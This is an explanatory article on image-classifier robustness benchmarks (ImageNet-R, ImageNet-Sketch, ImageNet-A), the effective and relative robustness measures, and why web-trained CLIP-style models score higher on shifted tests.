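ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two tests are not fully independent. Before adding them, Hendrycks and colleagues removed mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the whole "pirate ship" class, which Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly.

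The two sets change texture in different ways. A pencil sketch in ImageNet-Sketch mostly leaves it out, while a rendition in ImageNet-R can replace it. For example, a plush lobster has the texture of a soft toy, and an embroidered bird has the texture of thread. These are natural counterparts of the cat with elephant skin, although their makers usually changed the shape as well. Many renditions in ImageNet-R also have colours and backgrounds, which can help or mislead a classifier.

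### Unfamiliar styles and filtered photographs

The images in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R were not selected according to whether a classifier got them wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues describe no such filter for ImageNet-R, and their ResNet-50 classifies 36.1% of its images correctly. TensorFlow's catalogue states that ImageNet-R contains only images that ResNet-50 models misclassify, which seems to be an error, perhaps copied from a description of ImageNet-A.

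The 80 dragonfly images left in ImageNet-A after filtering illustrate the difference, because they show the insects in their natural colours and textures. If these images are like the rest of the set, many show the dragonfly small or in cluttered surroundings, so a classifier has to find it without being misled by the rest of the picture.

For ImageNet-Sketch, Wang and colleagues took 100 search results for "sketch of dragonfly" and kept about half, adding copies if there were too few. They did not remove drawings that ResNet-50 recognised. The dragonfly may be large and alone on a white page, which makes it easy to find, but the classifier has to recognise a long body and two pairs of wings from black lines.

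A classifier that recognizes dragonflies by the texture of their wings, even among leaves, might do well on the photographs but fail on the drawings. One that relies on the outline and needs a clear view of it might do the opposite.

Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch estimates how often a classifier is right about the kind of drawings that Google returns and people accept as correct. Because of the filter, accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't give a similar estimate for photographs from the web.

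Training ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the textures of artworks raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 41.5%, but added only 0.13 percentage points on ImageNet-A. Pre-training it on the larger ImageNet-21K added 9.24 points on ImageNet-A but only 1.1 on ImageNet-R. Gains on the two sets aren't directly comparable, because the filter used to build ImageNet-A pushed ResNet-50's starting score on it close to zero. Still, the size of these differences suggests that the two sets don't measure one general ability to handle difficult images.

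Hendrycks and colleagues take the gain from repainted photographs as support for the texture account. It does provide some support, because repainting makes the original textures useless as a guide to the class. However, the network still misclassified 58.5% of ImageNet-R, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes fell by 1 point. Part of the gain could also come from practice on similar pictures, since repainted photographs look somewhat like paintings, which ImageNet-R includes.

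### Limits of the two sets

A drawing of a dragonfly differs from a photograph of one in more than style. The artist chooses the pose, leaves out some details, exaggerates others and often omits the background. Some of these choices make the object easier to recognise and others make it harder, so the drop in accuracy from photographs to drawings is their combined effect. Salvador's *ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing* describes sets that avoid much of this problem by using software to convert ImageNet's own photographs into cartoons and coloured pencil drawings. Each picture can then be compared with its original, but the shift is synthetic, and the software's cartoons may differ from those a cartoonist would draw.

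Search engines also influenced what went into both sets. For ImageNet-Sketch, the 100 images that Google returned for "sketch of dragonfly" are not a random sample of the sketches people make. If Google's ranking favoured popular clip art or drawing lessons, for example, those styles would be overrepresented. In ImageNet-R, the mix of styles depends on the words the team searched for and on what Flickr users had uploaded and tagged. A different mix, such as one with twice as many origami animals, would probably change the scores.

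People then removed the images they thought didn't match their labels. This was necessary, but it probably also removed some correctly labelled drawings that were hard to recognise. Both sets therefore favour renditions that people recognise easily, and the gap between people and classifiers might be smaller on drawings in general.

The flipped and rotated copies in ImageNet-Sketch provide less information than separate drawings would, because a classifier that recognises a drawing will usually recognise its mirror image too. Rotation can also make a drawing harder to classify for reasons unrelated to style, since a classifier may have been trained on few images of upside-down buildings. These copies are concentrated in the classes for which good sketches were hard to find, so the scores for those classes are the least reliable.

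Ambiguous class names also cause trouble, since a search for "sketch of crane" can return both the bird and the machine. Checking by hand should catch most such mistakes, but Wang and colleagues missed the problem with "pirate ship". In other cases, both the label and the classifier's answer are defensible. AlexNet classified one image labelled "red wine" as "goblet", and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the picture shows part of a goblet.

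Some classes may be impossible to tell apart in a sketch even if every label is right. For example, two dog breeds that differ mainly in coat colour could look the same in black and white. Im4Sketch, a later dataset for testing whether classifiers trained on photographs can recognise sketches, merges ImageNet classes that a person would draw the same way. According to Papers with Code's *Im4Sketch* (2022), its photographs cover 874 categories, and it has sketches for 393 of them. ImageNet-Sketch keeps all 1,000 classes separate, so even a classifier that recognised drawings as well as people do would probably score below 100%.

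## Does a higher score on a shifted test mean a more robust classifier?

A higher score on a shifted test does not necessarily mean a classifier is more robust. Classifiers that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on shifted images too, so the higher score may only reflect a classifier that is better in general. Taori and colleagues therefore argue that a measure of robustness should control for accuracy on the reference test set.

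### Reference accuracy as a confounder

Taori and colleagues give an example with two models. The first gets 80% on the reference test set and 75% on the shifted one. The second gets 90% and 76%. The second model scores 1 point higher on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points between the two test sets, while the first loses 5. Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust. Reference accuracy is a confounder here because it influences the shifted score and differs between the two models. Comparing shifted scores alone therefore mixes its effect with that of robustness.

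Being more robust in this sense doesn't make a model more useful. For labeling the shifted images, the 90% model is the better choice because it gets more of them right. The distinction matters for explaining why a score went up. If a new training method raised accuracy on sketches only by making the classifier more accurate in general, other ways of improving the classifier would probably have helped just as much, and the gain doesn't show that the method helps with unfamiliar images in particular.

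Researchers still often use plain accuracy to measure robustness. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a general-purpose image encoder, reports a linear classifier's accuracy on several ImageNet variants "to evaluate out-of-distribution robustness". *ShortcutProbe* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce classifiers' reliance on shortcuts, treats achieving the best ImageNet-A score in its comparison as demonstrating robustness. It also reports the drop in accuracy from the ordinary test set to ImageNet-A. This drop takes reference accuracy into account, but only crudely, because the size of a normal drop depends on how accurate the model is.

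### The baseline curve

Taori and colleagues estimated the normal drop from 78 "standard" models, ranging from AlexNet to large, modern networks. These models were trained only on the usual ImageNet training set, without any technique meant to increase robustness. Each model is a point on a plot, with accuracy on the reference set on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the shifted set on the vertical axis. If the shifted set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, reference accuracy is measured on those classes only.

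Before fitting a line to the points, they rescaled both axes with the logit function,

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the logit, while going from 85% to 95% adds 1.21. This reflects the fact that 10 points are harder to gain when few errors remain. Taori and colleagues chose this scale because it gave the best straight-line fits, so its justification is empirical.

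On the new scale, the line is

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = w\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b,$$

where the regression supplies the slope $w$ and the constant $b$. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes a curve. The value $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy on the shifted set that one would expect from a standard model with accuracy $x$ on the reference set.

Effective robustness is the vertical distance from a model's point to this curve. If $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the reference set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted set, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

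$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained with 300 million extra images, gets 88.3% on ImageNet. The curve for ImageNetV2 predicts a drop of 8.6 points for a model that accurate. The actual drop is 7.5 points, so $\rho$ is 1.1 points.

A model with a positive $\rho$ can still be far from fully robust. People have checked the labels in these test sets, so an ideal classifier should score about the same on the reference and shifted images. People do score about the same on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. By that standard, EfficientNet-L2 has closed about an eighth of the gap.

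### Relative robustness

Effective robustness can also mislead, because a change to a model can raise $\rho$ while lowering accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure. If an intervention turns a model $f$ into a model $f'$, its relative robustness is

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

An intervention here is any change meant to make the model more robust, such as a new form of data augmentation. When the intervention is fine-tuning, $f$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\tau$ is the gain over that model.

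Taori and colleagues consider an intervention useful only if both measures are positive. A positive $\tau$ means the model gets more of the shifted images right after the intervention than before. A positive $\rho$ means it gets more of them right than a standard model with the same reference accuracy would.

In this invented example, the baseline curve is $\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = \operatorname{logit}(x) - 1$, and a model scores 80% on the reference set and 60% on the shifted set before fine-tuning. The table shows three possible results of fine-tuning it.

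| | Reference set | Shifted set | Predicted by the curve | $\rho$ | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 80% | 60% | 59.5% | +0.5 | |
| Tuning A | 86% | 67% | 69.3% | −2.3 | +7 |
| Tuning B | 81% | 64% | 61.1% | +2.9 | +4 |
| Tuning C | 70% | 52% | 46.2% | +5.8 | −8 |

Tuning A gives the largest gain on the shifted set, but a standard model that improved from 80% to 86% on the reference set would have gained even more. Rearranging the two definitions shows how the gain divides:

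$$\tau(f') = \big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f')) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))\big] + \big[\rho(f') - \rho(f)\big].$$

The first bracket is the gain expected from the change in reference accuracy, and the second is the change in effective robustness. For tuning A, they are +9.8 and −2.8 points, for a total gain of 7 points. For tuning B, they are +1.5 and +2.5, for a total of 4, so more than half of its gain is beyond what the curve predicts. Tuning C has the highest $\rho$, but it lowers accuracy on the shifted images by 8 points, so few people would want it.

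Simpler measures would not reveal the problem with tuning A. The drop between the two sets shrinks from 20 points to 19, and the ratio of shifted to reference accuracy rises from 75% to 78%. A standard model moving along the curve from 80% to 86% would have improved more on both, with its drop shrinking from 20.5 points to 16.7 and its ratio rising from 74% to 81%. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) calls this ratio "effective robustness", while noting that Taori and colleagues define the term differently, so figures given under that name in two papers may not be comparable.

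### What the 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions, most of them synthetic image damage at various strengths. Some models were standard, some had robustness interventions such as adversarial training or special data augmentation, and some were trained on much more data than the standard ones.

The standard models followed the line closely. The line's $r^2$, the share of the variation in the shifted scores that it accounts for, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for both ObjectNet and single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a set of video clips. It was only 0.83 for frames from YTBB-Robust, a similar set of YouTube clips. Taori and colleagues think the fit was looser there because the categories correspond poorly to ImageNet's, and perhaps because the video sets are small.

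The close fit across standard models with very different architectures suggests that a better architecture raises shifted accuracy mostly by raising accuracy in general. ResNet-152, for example, scores higher on ImageNet-A than the new ResNet-50, but it is also more accurate on ImageNet, with 78.3% against 76.1% for a standard ResNet-50, so its higher ImageNet-A score is not enough to show that it is more robust.

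Most interventions had little or no effect on $\rho$ for the natural shifts. The main exception was training on more data, which had a small effect. On ImageNetV2, $\rho$ was 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and about 1.5 for several networks trained on a billion Instagram images. Extra data did not always help. EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on Google's JFT-300M collection, had a $\rho$ of 1.1, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same collection had a $\rho$ of −0.23.

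These values are less impressive given how much standard models vary. In Taori and colleagues' full list, the standard models range from about −0.9 to +1.0 on ImageNetV2. Four ResNet-50s with standard training range from −0.77 to +0.31, although they share an architecture and a training set. A $\rho$ of 1.1 is therefore only just outside the standard models' range.

The ResNet-152 with the highest $\rho$ also shows why relative robustness is needed. It gets 76.2% on ImageNet, about 2 points less than a standard ResNet-152, so its high $\rho$ doesn't guarantee that it gets more of the ImageNetV2 photographs right. A ResNet-50 trained with extra web images is a clearer success. It gets 81.2% on ImageNet, about 5 points more than a standard ResNet-50, and its $\rho$ is 1.35, compared with −0.77 for the standard model. Both brackets in the equation above are positive, so its accuracy on ImageNetV2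 must also be higher.

Taori and colleagues tested whether the amount of data matters in itself by training models on subsets of ImageNet. Some subsets kept between half and 1/32 of the images, and others kept only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Less data lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models stayed on the same line. More images of the same kind therefore seem to improve accuracy without adding effective robustness, at least up to the size of ImageNet. Taori and colleagues suggest that the larger collections may help because their labels are more diverse or of better quality, or because the benefit appears only once a dataset is large enough.

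Adversarial training is a real case that resembles tuning C. In the ImageNet-Vid-Robust test, a classifier must correctly label a central video frame and up to 20 similar neighbouring frames, and a single mistake counts as a failure. The reference score is its accuracy on the central frame alone. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average $\rho$ of +4.3 points but an average $\tau$ of −8.5. Their predictions changed less from frame to frame than expected for their accuracy, but they had lost so much accuracy overall that a standard ResNet-50 did better on the test.

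### Effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

The values of $\rho$ were much larger on ImageNet-R than on ImageNetV2. The highest was 29.1 points, for a model trained on extra data, though such data may well contain renditions. The effect was again uneven, and several ResNets trained on 100 million Flickr images or on ImageNet-21K had a $\rho$ close to zero or negative.

Some interventions also worked without extra data:

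- A ResNeXt-101 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which makes altered training pictures by running photographs through a deliberately distorted neural network, had a $\rho$ of 11.2 points.
- An EfficientNet trained with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training, had a $\rho$ of 7.5 points. Its accuracy of 57.8% was the highest of any model without extra data.
- A network that combined adversarial training with layers designed to remove noise had a $\rho$ of 22.7 points and a $\tau$ of 5.7.

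The network with denoising layers has three times the $\rho$ of the AdvProp model, yet it gets fewer renditions right. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs is low, so the curve predicts a low score on renditions, and the network beats that prediction by 22.7 points ($\rho$). The intervention also produced a real gain in accuracy on renditions, but of only 5.7 points ($\tau$).

Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet-Sketch. EfficientNet-L2 and the models trained on Instagram images were well above the line, and the adversarially trained networks with denoising layers again had positive effective and relative robustness.

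### Fitting the curve for ImageNet-A

A single straight line does not fit the ImageNet-A results because the trend has a "knee" at ResNet-50's accuracy. A line fitted to models on both sides of the knee would be too high near it and too low at the ends. Models about as accurate as ResNet-50 would then seem to lack robustness, and the most accurate models would seem robust, even if all of them followed the usual pattern.

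Taori and colleagues fitted one line to the models less accurate than ResNet-50 and another to the more accurate ones. Measured against these lines, the robustness interventions made little difference on ImageNet-A.

Even with two lines, the values of $\rho$ are less certain on ImageNet-A than on other test sets. Above the knee, a 1-point change in reference accuracy changes the predicted score by at least 8 points. The reference set has 10,000 photographs, 50 for each of the 200 classes, so an accuracy of about 92% has a random error of roughly half a point either way. This error alone can move the prediction by about 4 points either way.

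### Models trained on different data

A more general problem with effective robustness is that the curve relies on reference accuracy as a fair measure of how good each model is. This is reasonable if all the models were trained on ImageNet. But a model trained on other images may do worse on ImageNet because its training images were less like ImageNet's. The curve then predicts a low score on the shifted set, and the model looks robust when it exceeds that prediction.

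In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that the choice of reference set can change which models appear more robust. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr images with text, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference set, but the ImageNet models did when the reference set was held-out YFCC images. In both cases, the advantage went to the models trained on data from a different source than the reference set.

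Their remedy is to control for both reference accuracies at once. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on one reference set and $y$ is its accuracy on the other, the baseline becomes

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x, y) = w_x\operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y\operatorname{logit}(y) + b.$$

This is a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is still the actual accuracy on the shifted set minus the predicted accuracy.

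Image-text collections don't come with class labels, so Shi and colleagues created reference sets from them. They searched each image's text or tags for ImageNet class names and kept the image only if exactly one class matched. They then set aside 50 test images from each class that had at least 100. This gave 22,550 test images in 451 classes for YFCC and 20,400 in 408 classes for LAION, an open collection of images and text from the web. Some of these automatic labels are probably wrong, since a caption can mention something that the picture doesn't show.

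Fitting the plane required models with many combinations of the two accuracies, so some were trained on parts of a single collection and others on mixtures of ImageNet with YFCC or LAION. The comparison with LAION used 107 models, including 37 trained only on ImageNet and 14 trained only on LAION. The table gives the average $\rho$ of these two groups in percentage points. Each baseline was fitted to all 107 models together, so the average for the ImageNet-only models is negative under the single-reference baseline.

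| Shifted set | ImageNet models, one reference set | ImageNet models, two reference sets | LAION models, one reference set | LAION models, two reference sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −1.21 | +0.05 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | −9.45 | −0.54 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −7.63 | −0.72 | +8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | −1.90 | +1.14 | +4.24 | +1.77 |

The two groups are about 19 points apart on ImageNet-R when ImageNet is the only reference set, but the difference almost disappears with both reference sets. The fit also improves, with $R^2$ rising from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R and from 0.281 to 0.937 on ImageNet-Sketch. The results for YFCC are similar but less extreme. The same happens with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. On one shifted version of it, the apparent advantage of models trained on ImageNet over the baseline shrinks from 3.91 points to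 0.56.

Adding a second predictor to a regression can never lower $R^2$ on the models used for fitting, so results for models left out of the fit are stronger evidence than an improved fit. Shi and colleagues tested OpenCLIP models trained on 400 million image-text pairs from LAION. The models' $\rho$ fell from 39.8 to 7.5 points on ImageNet-R and from 38.9 to −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch. The average over the four shifted sets fell from 22.6 to 1.3.

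The plane's predictions were sometimes worse than the single-reference curve's. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned their own LAION models on ImageNet in the usual way, the plane's average error on ImageNet-Sketch was 7.5 points, compared with 4.8 for the curve. The average $\rho$ of these tuned models over the four sets also changed sign, from −1.3 to +2.0, so whether they seem more or less robust than expected depends on the baseline.

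Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models generally have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. The CLIP models' accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is the same under either baseline and only the predicted accuracy changes, so they may still be better at recognising sketches. The LAION reference set may contain some drawings, since it comes from the same collection as the training images. Accuracy on it would then partly measure skill with drawings, and controlling for it would hide a real advantage. Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference sets are closer to each other than to the shifted sets, but acknowledge that sketches and renditions may be more familiar to models trained on very large collections.

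The method requires knowing what each model trained on, so it can't be applied directly to models with private training data, such as OpenAI's original CLIP. It also isn't meant to replace the single-reference measure for models that trained on the same data. The two measures can rank such models quite differently. For the LAION models on ImageNetV2, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.49 on a scale from −1 to 1.

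Recent work still controls for reference accuracy. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, cite effective robustness as a reason to compare new measures against strong baselines built on ordinary accuracy. They also note that pre-training and the choice of reference data affect the relationship. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same idea to language tasks, using regression to remove the effect of accuracy on familiar data before checking whether a model's results on different unfamiliar datasets still rise and fall together.

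Relative robustness needs no reference set or curve, because it compares two versions of a model on the same shifted images. This is especially helpful for a model like CLIP that is fine-tuned on ImageNet. Tuning makes ImageNet more familiar to the model, which raises the score the curve predicts on the shifted set. In the invented example, if tuning had raised reference accuracy from 80% to 86% but left shifted accuracy at 60%, effective robustness $\rho$ would have fallen by 9.8 points.

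## Why do models trained on web images score so much higher?

Models trained on web images score higher on drawings, such as those in ImageNet-R, largely because their training data contains many drawings. That doesn't explain their high scores on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gets about 2% of ImageNet-A and 36% of ImageNet-R right, while the best web-trained models get more than 90% on both without using ImageNet's labelled training images.

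### Recent scores

*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of CLIP-style models from Meta, trained on 5.4 billion web images with their accompanying text, then on 22 million captioned videos. The paper compares them with earlier models, including Google's CoCa and SigLIP 2. All the scores below are zero-shot.

| Model | Weights in image encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
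|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, base | 0.1 billion | 78.2% | 55.0% | 91.7% | 68.9% |
| Perception Encoder, base | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 62.4% | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 0.3 billion | 83.1% | 84.3% | 95.7% | 75.5% |
| Perception Encoder, large | 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 89.0% | 95.2% | 73.4% |
| CoCa | 1.0 billion | 86.3% | 90.2% | 96.5% | 77.6% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 77.4% |
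| Perception Encoder, largest | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 92.6% | 96.5% | 76.5% |

These results date from April 2025, so newer models may have passed them.

ImageNet-R no longer separates the strongest models, since the three largest in the table score within 0.1 points of each other. On ImageNet-Sketch, they score within 1.1 points of each other. Those scores are still far below 100%, but some of the remaining errors probably come from classes that look the same in a black-and-white drawing.

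ImageNet-A separates models better than ImageNet does, especially small ones. The two base models score almost the same on ImageNet but differ by 7.4 points on ImageNet-A. Perception Encoder is ahead on ImageNet-A but about 3 points behind on both rendition tests, so neither model is more robust on every test. The largest models now match or exceed the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their graduate students on ImageNet-A.

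Chat models that accept images are harder to compare because they answer in free text. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested several on 31,250 ImageNet validation images from 625 classes, matching each answer to the closest class name. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o got 76.4% and the open model Qwen3-VL got 68.7%, compared with 84.1% for the largest SigLIP 2. With corrected labels, the scores rose to 82.4%, 76.7% and 87.1%. The experiments used only ImageNet, so they don't show how well chat models recognise sketches. Newer chat models may well do better.

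### CLIP's zero-shot result

The turning point was CLIP in 2021. Radford and colleagues found that their zero-shot models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. For example, if a standard classifier gets 76% on ImageNet and 36% on a shifted set, the gap is 40 points. Closing 75% of it would leave 10 points, so a CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy would get 66% on the shifted set.

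CLIP's advantage extended beyond drawings. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose only about 6. ImageNetV2 contains the same kinds of photographs as ImageNet, so practice with drawings can hardly explain the difference.

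CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, any of which could have produced its higher scores. Its training set was far larger and came from a different source. It learned from captions instead of class labels, used captions again at test time, and was trained to match each image to its own text (a contrastive objective). Taori and colleagues had already found that shrinking ImageNet lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so Fang and colleagues set aside training set size and tested the other differences.

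### Do captions make the difference?

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both a caption and a class label. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training images. For 94% of these images, the text contained the name of the class.

They then trained two kinds of model on these images, both with the same ResNet-50 image encoder. One learned from the Flickr text in the same way as CLIP, and the other learned from the class labels like a conventional classifier. On most of the shifted sets, a caption-trained model was about as accurate as a label-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy. Neither kind was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

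The caption-trained models were weak, however. The best scored 31.5% on ImageNet, 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. Half a million captions may be too few to learn much about language, in which case the experiment would not show a benefit that appears with 400 million. Fang and colleagues partly answered this objection by starting from CLIP's text encoder, which OpenAI had already trained on all 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

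They also tried to match CLIP without a language model. They trained an encoder on about 15 million Flickr images from YFCC, without using the text. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The classifier's labels still came from the text, but only by searching it for class names.

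Results from later encoders trained without captions support the same conclusion. *DINOv2* (2023) reported a higher score on ImageNet-A than the best caption-trained model in its comparison, but lower scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Two years later, *DINOv3* reported scores comparable to those of the best caption-trained models on those two sets, and slightly lower than Perception Encoder's on ImageNet-A. Both encoders need a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels, so these scores are not zero-shot, but they show that an encoder can learn to represent drawings well without training on text.

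The wording of captions at test time doesn't explain the result either. Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred variations, including captions that surrounded the class name with random words. Some variations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering overall accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Contrastive training on ImageNet images gave little or no effective robustness.

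Fang and colleagues conclude that the choice of training images explains almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers collect hundreds of millions of varied images without paying anyone to label them.

### Copies of test images

If the training images matter most, one worry is that they include the test images. Both come from the web, so a model could have seen a test picture with a caption naming the object.

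*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study, by some of the same researchers, that tested whether web-trained models score higher because their training data contain images similar to the test images. The study started with LAION-400M, a version of LAION with 400 million images, and removed images that closely resembled others in the collection, leaving 199.7 million. These included exact or near copies of test images. The researchers then removed every image that was highly similar to one in ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch or three sets of ordinary photographs, about 12.2 million images (6%) in total. A CLIP model trained on the remaining 187.5 million still did well on the shifted sets, with only an insignificant drop.

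This is good evidence that CLIP doesn't depend on having memorised the test pictures, but it doesn't show that CLIP can recognise drawings after seeing only photographs. Removing a picture of a particular plush lobster, for example, leaves all the other plush animals in the training set. Removing only images similar to those in ImageNet-R took out about 3.4 million renditions and left 24.3 million, according to the later paper's estimate.

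### Domain contamination

Mayilvahanan and colleagues call this remaining problem "domain contamination". The training data contains the kind of image that is supposed to be unfamiliar to the model, even if it contains none of the test images. To measure the effect, they needed a web-scale training set containing only photographs.

They began by labelling 19,000 random LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous. They judged mainly by texture, counting images with fine, realistic texture as photographs and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. Collages, images that were mostly text and other mixed cases counted as ambiguous. One researcher did the labelling, and two others independently relabelled 3,000 of the images. The majority verdict matched the original label for 93% of these.

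Next they trained classifiers to sort the rest of the collection. They set the classifiers so that, in a validation sample, about 98% of the images accepted as photographs were photographs, and likewise for renditions. This gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They left the other 64% of the collection out of both sets because the classifiers' confidence was too low.

Web data contains a much larger share of renditions than ImageNet. At least 7.9% of LAION images are renditions, or 13.9% under a less strict setting, compared with 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet's training set. That is at least 16 million renditions in LAION and only about 5,000 to 15,000 in ImageNet. The few renditions in ImageNet don't seem to matter much. ResNet-50s trained on about a million ImageNet pictures classified as photographs did about as well on every test as ResNet-50s trained on a random sample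 of the same size.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used the classifiers to clean the test sets. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 ImageNet-R images, they counted 859 renditions, 22 photographs and 119 ambiguous images. The strict cleaning reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847 and ImageNet-Sketch from 50,889 to 34,564.

Finally, they trained small CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table shows their zero-shot accuracy on the cleaned tests, averaged over five sets of photographs, including ImageNet-A, and seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

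| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained only on photographs classified fewer than half as many renditions correctly as the model trained on a random sample. The difference was slightly smaller on the original, uncleaned tests, where the photograph-only model scored 22.0% and the random-sample model scored 40.7%.

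The random sample also contains many ambiguous images, so comparing it with the photographs-only set doesn't isolate the effect of renditions. The middle row avoids this problem because its training set contains only images the classifiers accepted as photographs or renditions. Replacing 13 million photographs, a little under a quarter of the total, with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than 1 point.

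The sets could still have differed in what their pictures showed. For instance, the web probably has more cartoons of lobsters than of radiators, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control for this. But if the photographs-only set had contained too few pictures of the test classes, accuracy on photographs should have fallen too, and it did not.

The result is less certain for today's largest models, which train on about a hundred times as many images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues think it still holds, because the relative loss in accuracy stayed about the same between 4 million and 57 million training images. On most rendition tests, a model trained only on photographs kept around 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on an equally large random sample. Their extrapolation is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on billions of images, where even a photographs-only set would be far more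 varied.

The models did learn something about renditions from photographs, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes. In another experiment, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on rendition tests. A model seems to learn features from photographs that also help with renditions, and then needs relatively few renditions to use those features well.

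### Why the scores on photographs also rose

Domain contamination in this sense does not explain the high scores on ImageNet-A. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found only 7 renditions in a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 ImageNet-A images. Their model trained only on photographs also had about the same effective robustness on ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet as models trained on the full mixture of web images, so web-trained models can get their advantage on unusual photographs from other photographs alone.

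The variety of web photographs is one likely cause. A model trained on photographs of stingrays on beaches, in nets and on plates is less likely to associate them with water. Part of the apparent advantage may come from using ImageNet as the only reference set, as Shi and colleagues argue.

Training methods and model size matter too. The base and largest versions of Perception Encoder were trained on the same web collection, yet they score 62.4% and 92.6% on ImageNet-A. The largest model also takes images at a higher resolution (448 by 448 pixels, compared with 224 by 224 for the base model), which could help it recognize the small objects common in ImageNet-A.

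Bolya and colleagues also improved their training method step by step while keeping the images and the amount of computing fixed. They tracked accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy across ImageNet and five shifted test sets. Ending training with larger images added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 to the average. Changing how the model encodes the position of each part of the image added 0.3 and 0.9. They concluded that more data mainly improves ImageNet accuracy, while better training methods can improve robustness.

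This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of Fang and colleagues that data explains nearly everything, because Bolya and colleagues report plain accuracy rather than effective robustness. On ImageNet-A, a small rise in reference accuracy normally comes with a much larger rise in the shifted score, so their models could have improved without any gain in effective robustness. The results do show that a model's ImageNet-A score can rise considerably without any new training images.

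### Tests aimed at CLIP's own weaknesses

The comparison between web-trained and ImageNet-trained models may also be unfair because of how the tests were built. ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch concentrate on images that are hard for ImageNet models, either because ResNet-50 misclassified them or because they are renditions, which ImageNet's makers tried to exclude. A model trained on other data will have other weaknesses, and these tests may contain few examples of them. On ImageNet-Hard, which Taesiri and colleagues filtered with a CLIP model, an ImageNet-trained transformer scored higher than CLIP, reversing their order.

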